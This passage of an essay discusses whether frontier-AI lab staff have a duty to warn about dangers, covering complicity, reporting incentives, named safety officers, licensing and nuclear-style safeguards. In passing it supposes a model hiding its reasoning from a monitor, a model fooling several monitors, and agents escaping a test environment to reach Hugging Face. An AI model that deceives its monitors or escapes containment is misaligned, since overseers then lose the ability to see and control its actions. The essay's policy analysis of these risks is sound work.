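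Michael Davis, who co-wrote the history of engineering codes described earlier, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account does not fit real whistleblowers. Many of them speak too late to prevent the harm, and many others change nothing. Roger Boisjoly's testimony about the Challenger launch, for example, came after the crew had died. Whistleblowers' own work is also usually part of the problem, so they are not bystanders who happen to see a danger.

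Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity. On this account, people must reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when all of the following hold:

- They learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they joined voluntarily.
- They believe that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong.
- They believe that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.
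- Both beliefs are justified and true.

The duty to speak does not depend on whether speaking will work. Resigning quietly may not be enough to meet it, because the work a person leaves behind can keep contributing to the wrong.

### A harm without precedent

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab builds the system that monitors a new model's reasoning. Tests show that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. The lab plans to let the model do most of the work of training its successor, and the researcher fears that the successor will escape human control and kill a great many people. The researcher has told the managers and the board about this fear, but the plan has not changed.

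De George would permit this researcher to go public. A duty to do so is harder to establish, because the test results would convince an impartial observer that the model hid its reasoning but not that a catastrophe would follow. No such catastrophe has happened before, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He was speaking privately, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, puts the chance that AI smarter than people will cause human extinction at around 50%. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) notes that nobody can test such predictions.

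De George's duty is therefore weakest for the newest dangers. An engineer can load a sample weld until it breaks, but the lab cannot safely let a model escape to see what happens, so fully convincing documentation might not exist until after an accident.

One way around this problem is to ask the researcher to document only that the lab lacks good grounds for thinking its plan is safe. The test results and the plan might be enough to show that. A monitoring system that the model can fool seriously weakens the "extremely strong case" that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said companies should have before training. This approach would also restore the burden of proof that Boisjoly said NASA normally placed on contractors before a flight. But it changes De George's condition substantially, because an impartial observer would no longer have to believe that the company's conduct is dangerous, only that nobody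 has shown it to be safe.

The researcher would also struggle to show that a warning would succeed. Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, but Congress has still not passed a law in response. Even if one lab stopped, a competitor might carry on. Labs do sometimes change course, though. The News International reports that OpenAI recently cancelled a model over safety problems and stopped training its most advanced models. It is unclear how much public warnings influenced these decisions.

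One could read De George's condition about success as weighing the likely benefit of a warning against what the researcher would lose by giving it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the lab's plan will kill 10,000 people, and a 5% chance that a warning would stop it. Speaking would then save five lives on average (0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000), which many people would think worth losing a job for. But if the researcher fears for all eight billion people on Earth, speaking would still save eight lives on average with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. On this reading, almost any worry about extinction would create a duty to speak. The condition about success would hardly restrict that duty, so its limits would have to come almost entirely from the condition about evidence.

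Davis's account avoids both problems, since the researcher needs neither documents that would persuade a stranger nor good odds. The complicity is also fairly clear, because the lab relies on the researcher's monitoring system to justify its plan. It is harder to show that the lab is doing wrong. Taking an unreasonable risk with other people's lives is wrong even if nobody is hurt, as with drunk driving, so the researcher could be right even if no catastrophe occurs. But colleagues who have seen the same test results may consider the risk reasonable, or think it would be worse to let a less careful company get there first.

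The account also excuses some people who could help. An accountant at the lab who hears about the tests over lunch probably has no duty to reveal them, because the accountant has not worked on the model. NSPE's rulings are stricter and can require engineers to report dangers outside their own assignment.

Complicity still seems the better basis for a duty inside a lab, because it applies to the people who understand the danger best and whose work the company depends on. A rule with penalties would have to drop Davis's condition that the whistleblower's beliefs are true, since no one can be sure of that beforehand. It could instead require an honest and reasonable belief, as the General Medical Council does.

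### Why a right to warn may not be enough

The simplest argument for a duty to warn is that a few insiders have evidence nobody else can get. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following its own safety framework, and that directors, senior managers and staff in other teams may not know either. If those few insiders have a right to warn but no duty, they decide whether anyone else finds out.

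A duty would also make it easier for a reluctant employee to speak. Someone who chooses to warn a regulator may look disloyal, alarmist or rich enough to leave. If the warning is required, the employee can tell colleagues they had no choice, as a witness under subpoena can, and the colleagues may believe it if they would have had to do the same.

The third argument is that people leave reporting to each other. The most common reason American doctors gave for not reporting a dangerous colleague was that they thought someone else was dealing with it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people know about a danger. Each would gain *b* if anyone reported it, but whoever reports it loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*, so each would rather someone else did it.

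If the people who know about a danger cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each stays silent with the probability that makes speaking and silence equally attractive. The chance that nobody speaks is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of people who know, *c* is the cost of speaking and *b* is the benefit of someone speaking. When the cost is half the benefit, that chance is 25% if two people know and about 48% if twenty do. So a danger that a whole team has noticed can be more likely to go unreported than one that only two people have seen.

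An expected penalty for silence reduces the net cost of speaking. If the penalty equals three fifths of *c*, the cost of speaking, the chance that all twenty stay silent falls from 48% to about 18%. Protection against retaliation also helps by reducing *c* itself, and a lab or a legislature could use both.

This is a simplification, since some people report dangers whatever the consequences for themselves. The penalty also works only if people who keep quiet expect to be found out. A lab may be better than most workplaces at identifying them, because its computers record who opened which test result. But staff who know this might avoid opening worrying results, or stop writing down their opinions of them. A duty to warn would therefore need a rule requiring certain people to read certain results.

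### What could go wrong

A duty to warn inside a frontier lab would be easier to defend if it covered specific events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a team skipping a test that the company had promised to run, rather than "danger" in general. AI staff have no agreed test of when a model is dangerous, and researchers at the same lab disagree about whether to fix the most worrying models or stop training them. It would be unfair to punish someone for failing to recognise a danger that half their colleagues also miss. Medicine has no exact test of incompetence either, but regulators still expect doctors to report the clear cases.

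The lack of a test also makes false alarms likely. If staff could be penalized for silence but not for a mistaken report, they would have a reason to report every doubt. A regulator might then miss a real danger among hundreds of trivial ones, and managers might stop reading the reports. This worry is reasonable, but compulsory reporting has not always produced too many reports. Australia's law for health workers produced fewer than 60 a month nationwide in the period that Bismark and colleagues studied. A report also doesn't have to prove correct to be useful. The NRC substantiates only about a fifth of the concerns it receives about reactors. But the NRC and the Australian regulator employ people who understand the work, and an AI regulator without such people could not sort good reports from bad ones.

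Reports might also spread dangerous knowledge. A researcher who finds that a model can design a virus would have to describe the finding to somebody, and a careless report could contain the design. Homewood and colleagues discuss the same risk for outside reviewers and cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest giving each reviewer access only to what the task requires, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. An employee's first report would only need to tell a cleared official what kind of danger exists and where the records are. These precautions are a reason to keep any duty to warn separate from the question of going public. A law that made researchers publish their evidence would be reckless, but few professional duties to warn require that.

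The objection about fairness is harder to answer. A junior tester on a temporary visa may see the same result as a vice-president but has much more to lose by reporting it. If a legislature created a duty to warn without strong protection, the tester could be penalized for not reporting and fired for reporting. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired were not junior, and their case is still unresolved two months later. Retaliation is also hard to prove, even in nuclear power. A sensible rule would give junior staff only the duty to tell a named person inside the company, and give someone senior the riskier duty to tell a regulator.

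The incident reports that new laws require still depend on staff speaking up. Staff would therefore still have a role if companies did the reporting, which critics could favor because companies have more money and lawyers than a tester.

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent organisation review whether a lab is following its own safety framework, which would fill some of the gap. In the lightest version, an accounting firm would look at how the lab is organised, and a bad result would not delay anything. In the most thorough version, technical experts would also examine codebases and monitoring systems, and the lab would delay certain actions until it complied in the key areas. The paper cites earlier research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not mentioned to senior managers. Answering a reviewer's question is easier than phoning a regulator because the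 employee doesn't have to make the first move.

Such reviews test only whether a lab keeps its promises, so a lab with inadequate promises could still pass. Even the thorough version would happen only once a year, and a lab can train and release several models in that time. Staff may also censor themselves if they expect their managers to see what they told the reviewer. Reviews would make a personal duty less important, but somebody would still have to report dangers that arose between them.

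### Named safety officers

A duty that applied to a few named people would avoid many of these problems. A lab would register, say, five officers with authority over testing, security and releases. They would have to tell a regulator within a few days if they had good reason to believe that the company was not dealing with a serious danger. Everyone else would have to tell an officer, and would keep the right to go to the regulator directly. Nuclear law divides responsibility in a similar way, except that junior staff have no personal duty to report.

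The officers would know that the duty was theirs, so they could not easily assume that someone else had made the report. A regulator would also know whom to question after an accident. Because the officers would be well paid and hard to replace, they would be better able to bear the burden of reporting.

The lab would choose the officers, which is an obvious weakness. It could appoint loyal managers or keep bad news from the officers. A law could reduce these risks by requiring the lab to explain to the regulator why an officer had left and to give written reasons for any dismissal. It could also make it an offence to withhold test results from an officer.

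The other weakness is that, while the EU has its AI Office, no American agency yet supervises frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises reactors. Until Congress creates one, officers at American labs might have to report to a state attorney general, who could punish a company for breaking the law but might not understand why a test result is alarming.

### Breaches of the lab's own thresholds

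A legislature would also have to decide what the officers must report, and it could base this on the labs' safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. A typical framework sets levels of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model at each level must have. Staff would then have to report if a model reached a level and the company went ahead without the required safeguards.

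This would largely solve the problem of documented evidence. If the framework requires working monitoring before a model may train another one, the researcher with the deceptive model can prove that the monitoring does not work, even without being able to prove that the model's successor will escape. An outsider could see that the lab had broken its rule without having a view on human extinction. The question for an ethics board or a court would become much more like those that NSPE and the NRC already answer.

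However, companies write their own frameworks, and a duty tied to them would give companies a reason to make them vaguer. Some companies already define acceptable risk by comparison with what competitors have released, as Homewood and colleagues note. Under such a rule, a model could become acceptable because another company had released something equally dangerous, and an employee could have nothing to report. A framework can also miss dangers its writers did not foresee, which is a serious gap for harms without precedent.

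A regulator could set a minimum list of events that staff must report whatever the framework contains, including any breakout from a test environment and any order to ignore a failed safety test. Legislators could revise the list as they learned more. For dangers outside the list, staff would probably have to have a right to warn rather than a duty, because it is hard to justify punishing people for missing a danger nobody had described. Of the designs considered here, a short list of reportable events combined with named officers seems the most workable. It would still leave out some of the worst dangers, and it depends on protection that most lab staff do not yet have.

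### Licensing

If officers needed a licence, breaching the duty would carry a penalty that their employer could not cancel. An officer who kept quiet about a failed test could lose the right to do that job at any lab, as a doctor can lose the right to practise at any hospital. The licence might also help an officer resist a manager's pressure to keep quiet, since the manager would be asking them to risk their career.

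The failed software exam shows that a voluntary licence would attract few people. A compulsory licence for all AI researchers would cover too many, because most of them never make a decision that could endanger the public. It would also be slow to set up. According to C+S Engineer, NCEES expected preparing its software exam to take two and a half to three years after approval, and an AI safety exam written three years ago would already be badly out of date.

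A legislature could instead license only the people who approve the training or release of a frontier model, just as only licensed engineers may seal certain drawings. The licence could depend more on experience and regular retraining than on a single exam. It would also make its holders responsible for checking the work, which matters if Coxon is right that lab staff no longer look closely at code written by AI. But, as with doctors, an employer could file a complaint to punish a licence holder for raising a concern, and the regulator would need to check for this.

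### David Robinson's nuclear comparison

The broadest proposal came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wanted labs to learn from nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this but that other people do.

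OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's proposal is mainly about preventing accidents, and none of the published accounts of it mentions a personal duty to warn, but the two ideas support each other. When a lab has several independent safeguards, someone can warn that one has failed while the others still hold, and can be wrong without much harm. A warning at a lab with only one safeguard has to be right and very fast.

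The comparison is weaker on the science. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat used fuel will give off and how long a pool of water will take to boil, but AI researchers have no equivalent way to calculate whether a model will deceive them. Robinson seems to accept this, since he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI. Until that science exists, adding layers of protection may help less than it does in a reactor, because a model that learns to fool one monitor might fool the others in the same way.

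A lab also has to try things whose results it cannot predict, whereas a power plant is supposed to do the same thing every day. But the lab doesn't have to run its experiments on systems connected to the internet. Robinson could fairly reply that researchers in other fields handle dangerous materials in sealed laboratories, and that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because OpenAI had not sealed its test environment well enough.

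Robinson did not think that regulations and new laws would be enough, according to The News International. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, a duty to report listed events would not have covered his main complaint. He was well placed to be one of the named officers, but a company can rush from launch to launch without crossing any threshold that an officer would have to report. The NRC uncovered the management problems at Saint Lucie by interviewing staff after a rise in reports. A regulator of AI labs would need the power to do the same, and enough reports from staff to know where to start.
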